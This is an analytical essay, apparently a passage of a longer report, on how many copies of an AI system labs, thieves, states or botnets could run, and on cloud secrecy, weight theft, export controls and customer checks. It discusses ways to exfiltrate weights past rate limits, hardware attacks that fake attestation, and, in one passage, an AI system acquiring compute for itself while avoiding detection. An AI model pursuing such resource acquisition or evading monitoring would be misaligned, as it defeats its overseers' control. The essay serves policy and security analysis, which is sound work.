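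### What AI laboratories have seen

AI laboratories are the best place to look for the effect of many copies on research, but their reports conflict. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant overall speed-up in its AI research. According to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to correct about 88% of the changes. They also remained central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

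These human steps act like the sequential part of a job in Amdahl's law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* treats the share of work that needs new human thinking this way. If the human steps took a quarter of the original time, an unlimited number of copies could make the research at most four times as fast.

DeepMind's assessment relied on a survey of 12 senior staff and an index built from 92 tests of its models. The index had grown by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. This 30% increase in the growth rate was not statistically significant, so the data are consistent with either no speed-up or a moderate one. DeepMind attributed the high score of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more investment and computing power.

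Six weeks later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. He told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to develop their successors, had sped up model development and improved performance. Mint's report of the interview, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), gives no measurement to support this, and the interview was about how Google was catching up with its rivals, a setting that encourages optimism. New models had come out since the October report, so he may have seen later evidence. For now, the October figures deserve more weight on the size of the effect, though he could still be right that there is one.

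METR estimated a larger effect at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the change. The low end of METR's range matches DeepMind's 30%, so the two laboratories may differ less than the headline figures suggest.

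Neither figure separates the effect of running more copies from the effect of running better ones, and both the number and the quality of copies changed over the period. OpenAI measured the improvement in quality. Among research tasks that take a person two to four hours, the share that agents could finish alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

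METR also reported no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent progress from speeding up further. That is the most direct evidence against the view that extra copies soon stop helping. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, so outsiders can't check how close Anthropic's researchers were to running out of chips for experiments.

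## Rented or own computers, and the cost of secrecy

Renting is the quickest way for a project to get more computers, but Bostrom noted that a project that cares about secrecy may prefer to own them. A cloud company knows who its customers are and how many chips each one rents, because it bills them. It can also see when the chips are busy, how much electricity they draw and how much data enters and leaves the building. In a large training run, thousands of chips pause together to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in step. Chips that serve users tend to be busier by day than by night. A provider can therefore probably tell when a customer has stopped training and started running copies of the system, even without reading their output.

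Customers who rent computers normally encrypt a model's weights on disk and while sending them. But chips can't do useful arithmetic on ordinary encrypted numbers, so customers have to decrypt the weights to run the model. Whoever controls the software underneath the customer's program could then copy the weights from memory. Contracts forbid this, and a cloud company caught doing it would lose the trust of its other customers.

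That is probably enough for most businesses, but it is less reassuring for an AI developer whose cloud provider also builds AI. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "gain insight" into its computing needs and use this in their own strategies, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. They might also give their own AI products priority for the chips. The same companies sell Claude to their cloud customers, and these sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). So they can see much of the demand for Claude as well as the hardware that runs it.

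### Encrypting data while a chip uses it

A customer can reduce the risk with "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside protected hardware. The processor sets aside a region that the cloud company's software can't read. Before sending the weights, the customer requests proof of what the machine is running. The chip makes a digital fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. If the signature and fingerprint are right, the customer sends the key that unlocks the weights.

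Confidential computing seems to slow a model only slightly. Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found an average speed loss of less than 7% for typical language-model requests on an H100, and almost none for the largest model they tried, which had 70 billion weights. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data as it moves between the server's ordinary processor and the GPU, which matters less for a large model because it spends most of its time computing on the GPU. At a 7% loss, a cluster that could run 10,000 copies would run about 9,300 at the same speed.

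Secrecy is easier to protect on one chip than on many, however. A model with a trillion weights has to run on many chips, which exchange partial results at every layer, and somebody who tapped the connections could read them. The H100 doesn't encrypt its direct links to other GPUs. Nvidia added this encryption to its Blackwell chips and says they run almost as fast with it as without, but Nvidia has an interest in selling them, and the 2024 measurements don't show whether the claim holds for a rack of 72 chips.

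The bigger weakness is physical access. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's memory and its motherboard and records the data passing between them. They used it to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD servers, which let them fake the proof that a machine is protected. They could also undermine Nvidia's version, because it relies on the processor next to the GPU. The chipmakers replied that their protections were never meant to stop physical attacks, but a cloud company has physical access to every machine it rents out. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a provider's curious administrator or a hacker who has broken into its software, but much less well against a provider determined to read its customers' data.

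Even perfect encryption would hide only the contents of a customer's work, and the provider would still know how many chips the customer had and for how long. A developer that wanted to hide a sudden jump from one copy to 10,000 would have to pay to keep its chips busy with something else beforehand. Encrypted traffic can also reveal information, because chatbots usually send their replies a few tokens at a time. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that the size and timing of the encrypted packets were often enough to pick out conversations on a chosen topic.

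### More sites and more staff

A company that owns its computers doesn't have to trust a cloud provider with its weights, but adding computers creates other risks. In the standard study of the subject, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from hacking to bribing staff. They also defined five levels of security, the highest of which should stop the most capable state hackers. They didn't think a company could reach that level soon, or without help from a government. Two of their most urgent recommendations were to keep every copy of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, and to cut the number of people who can reach them.

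A developer that wants as many copies as possible spreads them across many sites. Forkast, a trade publication, lists Anthropic's computing at Amazon, Google and Microsoft sites, at Colossus 1 in Memphis and, under a $10 billion contract, at a hydro-powered site in Norway. If each site has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, independently of the others, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives about a 10% chance of at least one leak across ten sites, and 39% across fifty. The 1% is invented, and real sites aren't independent, because they share software and staff, so one flaw might expose all of them at once. But adding sites still raises the risk, since a thief needs only one complete copy of the weights.

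Scale also weakens a defence that depends on the weights file being large. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it had begun to limit the rate at which data could leave the systems that hold its weights. The weights are so much larger than the text a model writes that a limit that hardly affects customers can make theft very slow. The rack running Kimi K2.6 writes at most about 360,000 tokens a second. At four bytes a token that is 1.4 megabytes a second, so a thief held to that rate would need four days to take the 500-gigabyte file. A site with a thousand such racks sends out a thousand times as much text, and if the operator limits only the total leaving the building, a thief could take the whole file in about six minutes. The operator can limit each rack separately, but must then set and monitor a thousand limits.

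How much secrecy slows expansion depends on which precautions a developer takes. Encryption reduces capacity by a few per cent, but restricting the weights to a few sites can reduce it much more. If Anthropic had put a secret model only on Colossus 1, it could have run about a fifth as many copies as on Colossus 1 and its end-2025 fleet combined. Even so, at 30 copies for every eight H100s, Colossus 1 has room for about 1.1 million copies of a model the size of Kimi K2.6.

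Security can also delay the next model. According to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed training a powerful new model over security concerns. A headline in Hindustan Times describes a month-long pause in training. By the earlier arithmetic for pauses, a month's delay would allow at most about 8% more copies, so the lost month probably matters more to Anthropic than the extra copies.

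*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might organise a national project, has the same difficulty. It proposes that the government weigh how well it can control AI before choosing which abilities to develop, but immediately adds that this has to be balanced against the need for speed, because China is a real contender.

### Buildings that anyone can photograph

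Very large data centres are hard to hide. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which the building has to remove. Epoch AI began publishing a database of the largest AI sites in November 2025, using satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its researchers count the cooling units on the roofs and beside the buildings, measure their fans and work out how much heat they can remove. From that they estimate the site's electrical power and, roughly, its number of chips. At the ratio of chips to power implied by OpenAI's figures for the end of 2025, a building that can cool 100 megawatts could hold about 90,000 H100-equivalents.

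Outsiders can sometimes also see whether a site is running. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, published thermal images of xAI's Memphis site that showed more than thirty gas turbines giving off heat. xAI had applied for permits for fifteen.

But a roof shows only H, the available hardware. The number of copies also depends on f, the hardware each copy needs, and on what the owner has chosen to run. In Dean's example, the same thousand chips ran either 440,000 slow copies or 1,000 fast ones, and the two would look the same in a satellite image. A photograph also can't show which of several tenants is using the building.

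AI systems that use little power are harder for outsiders to detect. The 34 servers that could run 1,000 copies of Kimi K2.6 draw about 10 kilowatts each, or about 350 kilowatts in total, roughly the average use of 300 American homes. A hundred thousand copies would need about 34 megawatts, the load of one ordinary data centre among very many. If the first capable system needs this little power, its owner can hide a large number of copies. If each copy needs the output of a power station, the system will be easy to locate, but its owner will be able to run only a few copies.

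### Who owns the chips

Among leading developers, Google, Meta and SpaceX own large numbers of chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented theirs. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, which draws on audited accounts leaked to the press.

Anthropic's position is now the clearest, because going public forced it to publish its contracts. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Its computing bill for the same months was $8.9 billion. The $321.4 billion in the title is for leases it had signed that hadn't yet begun. The terms below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes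 to R&D* (2026). TPUs are AI chips that Google designs.

| Supplier | Amount | Until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased TPU equipment) | about $161 billion | five years from each delivery | only after a default |
| SpaceX (Nvidia chips) | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google (TPUs) | at least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | only if Google breaks the contract |
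| Amazon (its own chips and others) | at least $110 billion | April 2036 | only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft (Nvidia chips) | at least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | only for a breach or late delivery |

Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips. Reuters reported from an earlier draft of the filing that about 80% of the spending planned at the time could not be cancelled or was due regardless of use (*Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, carried by CNA). This gives Anthropic a reason to keep its chips busy running copies of some AI system. Because the rent is due anyway, an internal copy only takes up chips that could have done other work.

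The Broadcom lease shows why legal ownership is a poor guide to secrecy. Epoch AI explains that a separate company borrows from investors, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the loan. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can take the racks. Anthropic is legally a tenant, but it may have more control over these machines than over those it rents from Amazon, because it can choose the building and the people who run it.

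Anthropic calls this approach Anthropic Direct. It leases chips directly and puts them in dedicated data centres that other companies operate, the first of which opened in 2026. It reserves the buildings early and chooses the chips later. Anthropic presents the approach mainly as a way to save money and depend less on its rivals, but it also means fewer rivals can watch the work. Outsiders can still learn about it, because the operator's staff enter the building, the lenders need to know what they are paying for, and some of the sites will have their own gas generators, which are easy to photograph.

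A private company can disclose much less about this. Anthropic left the table of its contractual obligations blank in its first confidential draft, five later drafts and the public filing of 26 October, then gave a total of $895.4 billion on 2 November, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that eight days later the total was $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due by September 2027. That year's payments are nearly twice what Anthropic was spending on computing in the autumn of 2026, so outsiders can now see roughly how fast it expects to grow.

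### Models that stay inside

The filing is much less informative about copies. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, and free users at most another 7%. That leaves at least 66%, or $5.9 billion, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic doesn't publish how it divides that sum, or the power or number of its chips.

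If a tenth of the $5.9 billion was spent on internal copies, at $2 an hour for each H100, it would keep about 68,000 H100s running day and night, enough for about 250,000 copies of a model like Kimi K2.6. Half would be enough for about 1.3 million. Anthropic's best models are probably larger, so both copy counts are probably too high, but an outsider can't say by how much.

Some of those copies are of models that the public has never used. In August, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report a "Model 2" that was better than its released models at many internal tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it "heavily" for coding, agent work and producing data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, so Model 2 may be an ordinary by-product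 of research.

The question became more serious in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. One idea was to sell the models' results in fields such as science and mathematics while keeping the models themselves. The sources are anonymous but numerous, and neither company contradicted the main point in its reply. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed some early training to allow for more security.

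If developers keep their strongest models internal, outsiders lose most of the evidence they have used to count copies. A released model has a price and a measurable speed. METR can test how many tokens it needs for an hour of programming, and Epoch AI can compare its estimates with the number of messages users send. Outsiders may have none of this evidence for an internal model. Analysts could still estimate the developer's chips from its contracts and buildings, but they would have to guess the footprint of each copy and the share of chips that run copies, so their count could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

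If Anthropic cut off its customers, it would increase the computing it keeps for itself by at most about half, and it would lose the revenue that pays for its rented computers. It would have more reason to cut customers back gradually, which might look like an ordinary shortage from outside.

### Who should know

The developer gains most from secrecy, because rivals learn less about which methods work and thieves learn less about where to look. It may also pay less to rent chips, since a cloud company that knows its customer has a system worth billions can ask for a higher price when the contract ends. Some secrecy may also benefit the public, because news that one laboratory had a breakthrough running in a million copies could push the others to hurry.

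Lenders and shareholders want disclosure because they could lose money if Anthropic can't pay. Rivals want other companies to disclose but don't want to do so themselves. The public's interest is mostly in safety, for which internal use matters as much as release. The system that Bostrom worried about does its most important work inside the project, improving the next system, and a developer could increase the number of copies a thousandfold without selling any of them. Mills also reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

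After that article appeared, Representative Greg Casar called on Democrats to make oversight of the laboratories a priority, and Senator Brian Schatz said that waiting until the following year would be indefensible, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Neither proposed a particular rule in those remarks. A law California passed in 2025 already requires the largest developers to regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, but it doesn't require them to count copies.

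A stronger rule could require developers to tell a government agency, in confidence, how much of their computing runs unreleased models, how many tokens those models produce and what work they do. Tokens would be a better unit than copies, since a developer can halve its number of copies by making each one faster. Reporting shouldn't be expensive. Anthropic, for example, already has software that assigns its work to chips across its suppliers, which requires most of this information.

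One objection is that an agency holding these reports for every laboratory would be an obvious target for spies. Another is that a government might use them to demand access to the strongest models for itself. Publishing only broad totals, after a delay, would reduce the first risk but do little about the second. A government would also need a way to check the reports. It could compare them with the cloud company's bills if the developer rents its computers, but if the developer owns its chips and buildings, the government would have to rely on electricity meter readings and whatever its inspectors were allowed to see.

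## Who else could run the copies

Running copies of an AI system takes its weights and enough chips. The developer has both, but others may have only one. Anyone with an internet connection can download the weights of some models, though few people own a rack of chips. A cloud company has plenty of chips but can't run another company's private model without permission.

### Weights that anyone can download

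Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back or decide how many copies run. The available hardware, H in the fraction H/f, is then all the hardware that the model's users can buy or rent.

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and American companies have adopted them quickly. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, spent seven months investigating this. In their November report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they attribute the rapid adoption to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to that of the best models. Airbnb uses models from the Chinese company Alibaba in customer support, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, and the food delivery company DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding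 tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Nobody can count the copies of open-weight models, because companies can download the weights and run them on their own machines. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter has no record of companies that run the models themselves, so the chairmen think its data could "drastically understate" the real use.

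American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Some of that gap is probably profit, so the same chips can't necessarily run 30 times as many copies of a Chinese model.

Garbarino and Moolenaar want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contracts and remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at great expense. They also want a national programme to build American open-weight models. These are recommendations so far, but according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, an order made public in October already bars the Chinese company DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models.

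Uren finds the chairmen vague about the specific security risks, since any AI system might have faults that are hard to detect. Uren worries more that American laboratories won't be able to compete. Neither side's proposals would reduce the number of copies people can run. A ban would change which models federal agencies use, and a good American open-weight model would give everybody another system to copy.

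If the first very capable system is private, other people must wait for an open model that matches it. By then each copy should be cheaper. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of performance fell thirteenfold per year, and at that rate the same work would cost about 28% as much six months later. A developer that keeps its weights private can therefore delay the spread of copies, but if an open model catches up, the copies will run on many people's chips.

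### Stolen weights

Theft could let others run copies sooner. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA models, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Developers of private models take much greater precautions, but a successful thief would avoid the whole cost of training and pay only for the computers needed to run the model.

At the price Amazon charged for an H100 in October 2026, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1.7 billion even if the chips ran at full speed throughout. If the trained system were the size of Kimi K2.6, someone who stole its weights could rent enough servers to run 1,000 copies for about $273,000 a week. The thief would gain much less if each copy needed a lot of hardware, because they would need as much of it as the developer does.

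The thief also gets only the version of the model that existed on the day of the theft. The developer keeps its staff and the newer models it is working on, and the stolen weights lose much of their commercial value as cheaper models catch up. The weights may remain dangerous for longer, because a model that can help with a cyberattack can still do so after a better one appears.

A government could run far more copies than an ordinary criminal. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of that firm's research, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At the ratio of chips to power in OpenAI's figures for the end of 2025, that would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Anthropic had at the time. They would have room for about 5 million copies of a model the size of Kimi K2.6. The estimate is rough, and many companies probably already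 use these chips, but a state that stole a model of that size would be unlikely to run short of hardware for it.

A rival without a model's weights can also imitate it by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The House chairmen allege that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American systems. Distillation is slower and less certain than stealing the weights, because it requires a training run and produces a different model that may lack some of the original's abilities.

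### Hijacked computers

Bostrom suggested that a project might get more hardware by using a botnet, a network of computers that somebody controls without their owners' knowledge. For a long time, ordinary PCs held most of the world's general-purpose computing power. Research notes that Vipul Naik compiled for MIRI in 2014 cite an estimate that PCs had 66% of the installed capacity in 2007, compared with 3% for servers and mainframes. PC owners used only 6% to 9% of their machines' capacity.

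PCs are badly suited to large language models, however. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes, and a PC might have 8 gigabytes of memory to spare, so holding one set of weights would take about 63 machines. Each token would have to pass through all 63 in order, which would take about 1.9 seconds if a message between two homes takes 30 milliseconds. At that speed, an agent would need about three weeks for a million-token task. The machines could process other copies' tokens in the meantime, which would raise their total output, but each copy would still be slow.

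People also switch off their home computers. If each computer has a 1% chance of disconnecting in a given hour, the chance that all 63 stay connected is 53%. In 2022 volunteers in the Petals project tried a version of this with better machines. They ran a model with 176 billion weights at about one token a second, using consumer graphics cards connected over the internet.

A small model doesn't need to be split across a chain of machines. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 4 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, so it fits on one PC. If the PC can read 50 gigabytes a second from memory, it can generate about 12 tokens a second, slightly faster than a person thinks. A million such PCs could run a million copies, but each copy would be much less capable than a leading model. As developers make small models more capable, botnets may become a realistic way to run copies of systems that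 once needed a data centre. They are much less useful for running the first system of a new kind, which is likely to be large.

The biggest botnets also have little computing power compared with a leading developer's fleet. In May 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had shut down the 911 S5 botnet, which had infected machines at more than 19 million internet addresses. If every address were a separate PC that could do 10^12 FLOP/s, a reasonable figure for one without a gaming graphics card, together they would equal about 19,000 H100s, or 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The operators sold access to the addresses and didn't use the machines for computing.

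Criminals who want computing power have had more success with data centres:

| Case | Reported scale |
|---|---|
| Arrest in Ukraine, January 2024, over hijacked cloud accounts | More than a million virtual computers, which mined about $2 million of cryptocurrency |
| Nebraska man who pleaded guilty in December 2024 to defrauding two cloud companies | $3.5 million of computing, used to mine about $1 million of cryptocurrency |
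| Stolen accounts for language models, described by the security firm Sysdig in 2024 | Up to about $46,000 a day charged to one victim |
| Break-ins to AI servers, described by the security firm Oligo in 2024 | Hundreds of clusters, some for seven months |

A virtual computer is a share of a real one, so a million of them may be much less hardware than it sounds. At Amazon's October 2026 price, $3.5 million would rent about 70 H100s for a year. The Sysdig case is more relevant to running copies, because the intruders used models that the cloud company already ran and didn't need any weights. At $25 per million output tokens, $46,000 buys about 1.8 billion tokens. Based on token counts from METR's software tests, that is roughly as much work as 230 to 2,300 people do in a day.

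Oligo estimated that attackers might have reached machines and computing worth almost $1 billion. At $25,000 per H100, that would equal 40,000 chips, or about 2% of OpenAI's fleet. This is an upper estimate of what attackers could have used.

People who hijack computers have mostly used them to mine cryptocurrency, because that work splits into independent pieces and continues if any one machine is lost. Copies of a large model need many well-connected chips that stay online while the copies run, and the owner of such a cluster would probably notice its own work slowing down or its bill rising.

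An AI system that tried to obtain computing power for itself would face the same limits on memory and connections as a human thief, and the same risk of detection, though it might also be able to earn money to pay for chips. Developers and cloud companies therefore have reason to look for unexplained use of their chips by AI systems as well as by people.

### If somebody had all of it

In an older, much more extreme scenario, a new superintelligence steals most of the world's hardware. Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, asked how many human-level minds that would give it. She put the world's computing hardware at a couple of hundred exaFLOPS or more (one exaFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP/s). Published estimates of the brain's computing power ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18.

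At the median estimate of the computing power a brain needs, the world's hardware would run about a hundred to a thousand minds. Grace compared this to the staff of a company that spends a few hundred million dollars a year on wages. Even at the lowest estimate, the hardware would run fewer than 100 million minds, or about 1% of the world's population. She called the numbers "very sketchy" but preferred a sketchy projection to none.

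Both figures in Grace's calculation, for the world's hardware and for the brain's computing power, have since changed a lot. The world's AI chips alone will come to 40 to 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, 200 to 300 times Grace's figure for all computers. Colossus 1 by itself, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, exceeds that figure. Grace mostly assumed that hardware would grow 25% a year, which would have made it only nine times larger after ten years. Carlsmith's 2020 estimate for the brain was about 10^15 FLOP/s, a thousandth of Grace's median.

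| Hardware | Minds at 10^18 FLOP/s each | Minds at 10^15 FLOP/s each |
|---|---|---|
| Grace's world total for 2016 (200 exaFLOPS) | 200 | 200,000 |
| AI chips sold by the end of 2026 | 40,000 to 60,000 | 40 to 60 million |

The change in the brain estimate matters more than all the chips made since. Language models need still less arithmetic. By Davidson's figures, a copy of GPT-4 writing 13 tokens a second uses about 1.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, less than the lowest estimate for the brain in Grace's list. In theory, the hardware of 2016 could have run about 15 million such copies, but much of it was in machines that couldn't have held the weights. A thief today would have the same problem with hardware outside the data centres.

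### Export controls and rented chips

Governments can most easily limit copies by controlling chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that a government can keep chips from a buyer much more easily than it can stop data, algorithms or trained models from spreading. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and large clusters are easy to detect.

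American rules follow this reasoning, although the government has changed its mind several times.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limits on selling advanced AI chips to China | In force since 2022, though the government approved some sales in December 2025 |
| Licence for exporting the weights of the largest private models | Never enforced, and formally repealed on 19 November 2026 |
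| Licence for overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to rented computing | Passed by the House but not law |
| Identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies | Proposed in January 2024, still only a proposal in May 2026 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export office, issued the rule on weights. It covered private models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and BIS would normally have refused export licences except for a list of allied countries, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The rule would have affected where developers could place their own copies abroad. It would not have stopped someone who stole the weights from running them, and it never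 covered open-weight models.

The chip rules kept Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but left a large gap, because the companies could apparently rent time on the same chips elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity wasn't an export, because the customer receives no hardware or software.

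Since 19 November, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know that it provides companies based in China or about twenty other countries with computing equivalent to more than about 758 H100s. A data centre that already serves such companies has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, not just apply for one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). BIS also began requiring licences to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

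The rule covers running models as well as training them. It can apply even when the data centre's direct customer isn't Chinese, if that customer provides models to a Chinese company. A limit of 758 H100s is tiny for training a leading model, but it allows many copies to run. The 94 servers that fit under it could hold about 2,800 copies of Kimi K2.6, each with a record of 128,000 tokens. Four of Nvidia's GB200 racks would fit under it instead, and they could hold about 11,000 copies. The numbers differ so much because BIS measures arithmetic speed, while the number of copies depends heavily on memory.

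Supporters of the rule argue that export controls accomplish little if a Chinese company can rent what it can't buy. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the Remote Access Security Act, called renting "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

The objections are partly legal. BIS had pressed Congress to pass Lawler's bill, apparently because it thought it needed the authority, and then issued the rule without the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the power to impose the whole rule. BIS also says that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023, which surprised many of the companies involved.

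There are also practical objections to the rule. A chip seller now has to find out who its customer's customers are, and BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation if the data centre won't provide enough information. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese laboratories may train at home and run their models abroad. That would be easier than the reverse, because copies, unlike a training run, don't need one large cluster. BIS adds up the computing at separate data centres only if they are linked.

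Smuggling weakens every version of these controls. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied computing to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department asked for its sales records. The proposed Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have location tracking, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). Senators have added a version of the bill to their annual defence bill.

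### Knowing the customer and cutting them off

The new rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. It therefore doesn't apply to a foreign company that rents chips in Virginia.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 2024) was meant to deal with this. KYC stands for "know your customer", a phrase from banking law. The rule would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to check each foreign customer's identity before opening an account. They would collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and keep the records for two years after the account closed.

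The Nebraska case supports checks of this kind, since the man opened accounts under the names of companies he controlled and lied about why he needed so much computing. Identity checks alone, however, would miss part of the problem with copies. The proposal would also require reports on the training of large models, but a customer who had stolen a finished model would have no training to report.

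The libertarian Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* opposes broad identity requirements for AI. It argues that they would expose private information, discourage speech and drive innovators away from security work, and that governments should first try heavier penalties, better enforcement and better security. These are good reasons not to check every chatbot user, but weaker reasons not to check customers who rent hundreds of advanced chips, since there are few of them and most are companies that already sign detailed contracts. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such rules for similar reasons. However, a limit low enough to catch a thief with 34 servers would also catch many ordinary businesses.

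Cloud companies can also stop serving a customer without a new law. In January 2021 Amazon cut off the social network Parler with about a day's notice, and Parler was offline for about a month before it returned with another host. A provider can therefore stop copies within hours, but unless other providers also refuse the customer, it may lose only a few weeks, and with 34 servers to replace it might lose only a few days.

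Providers' power to suspend accounts also worries people who have nothing to do with stolen models. A handful of companies could decide which developers may operate, and the largest of them sell AI themselves. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the main risks of governing AI through computing power. Requiring providers to give reasons and allow appeals would reduce that risk, but a thief could keep the copies running during an appeal unless the provider suspended the account first.

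People who own their chips and run open weights on them have no provider to check their identity or close their account. Unless they have broken a law, nobody has grounds to switch off their copies.
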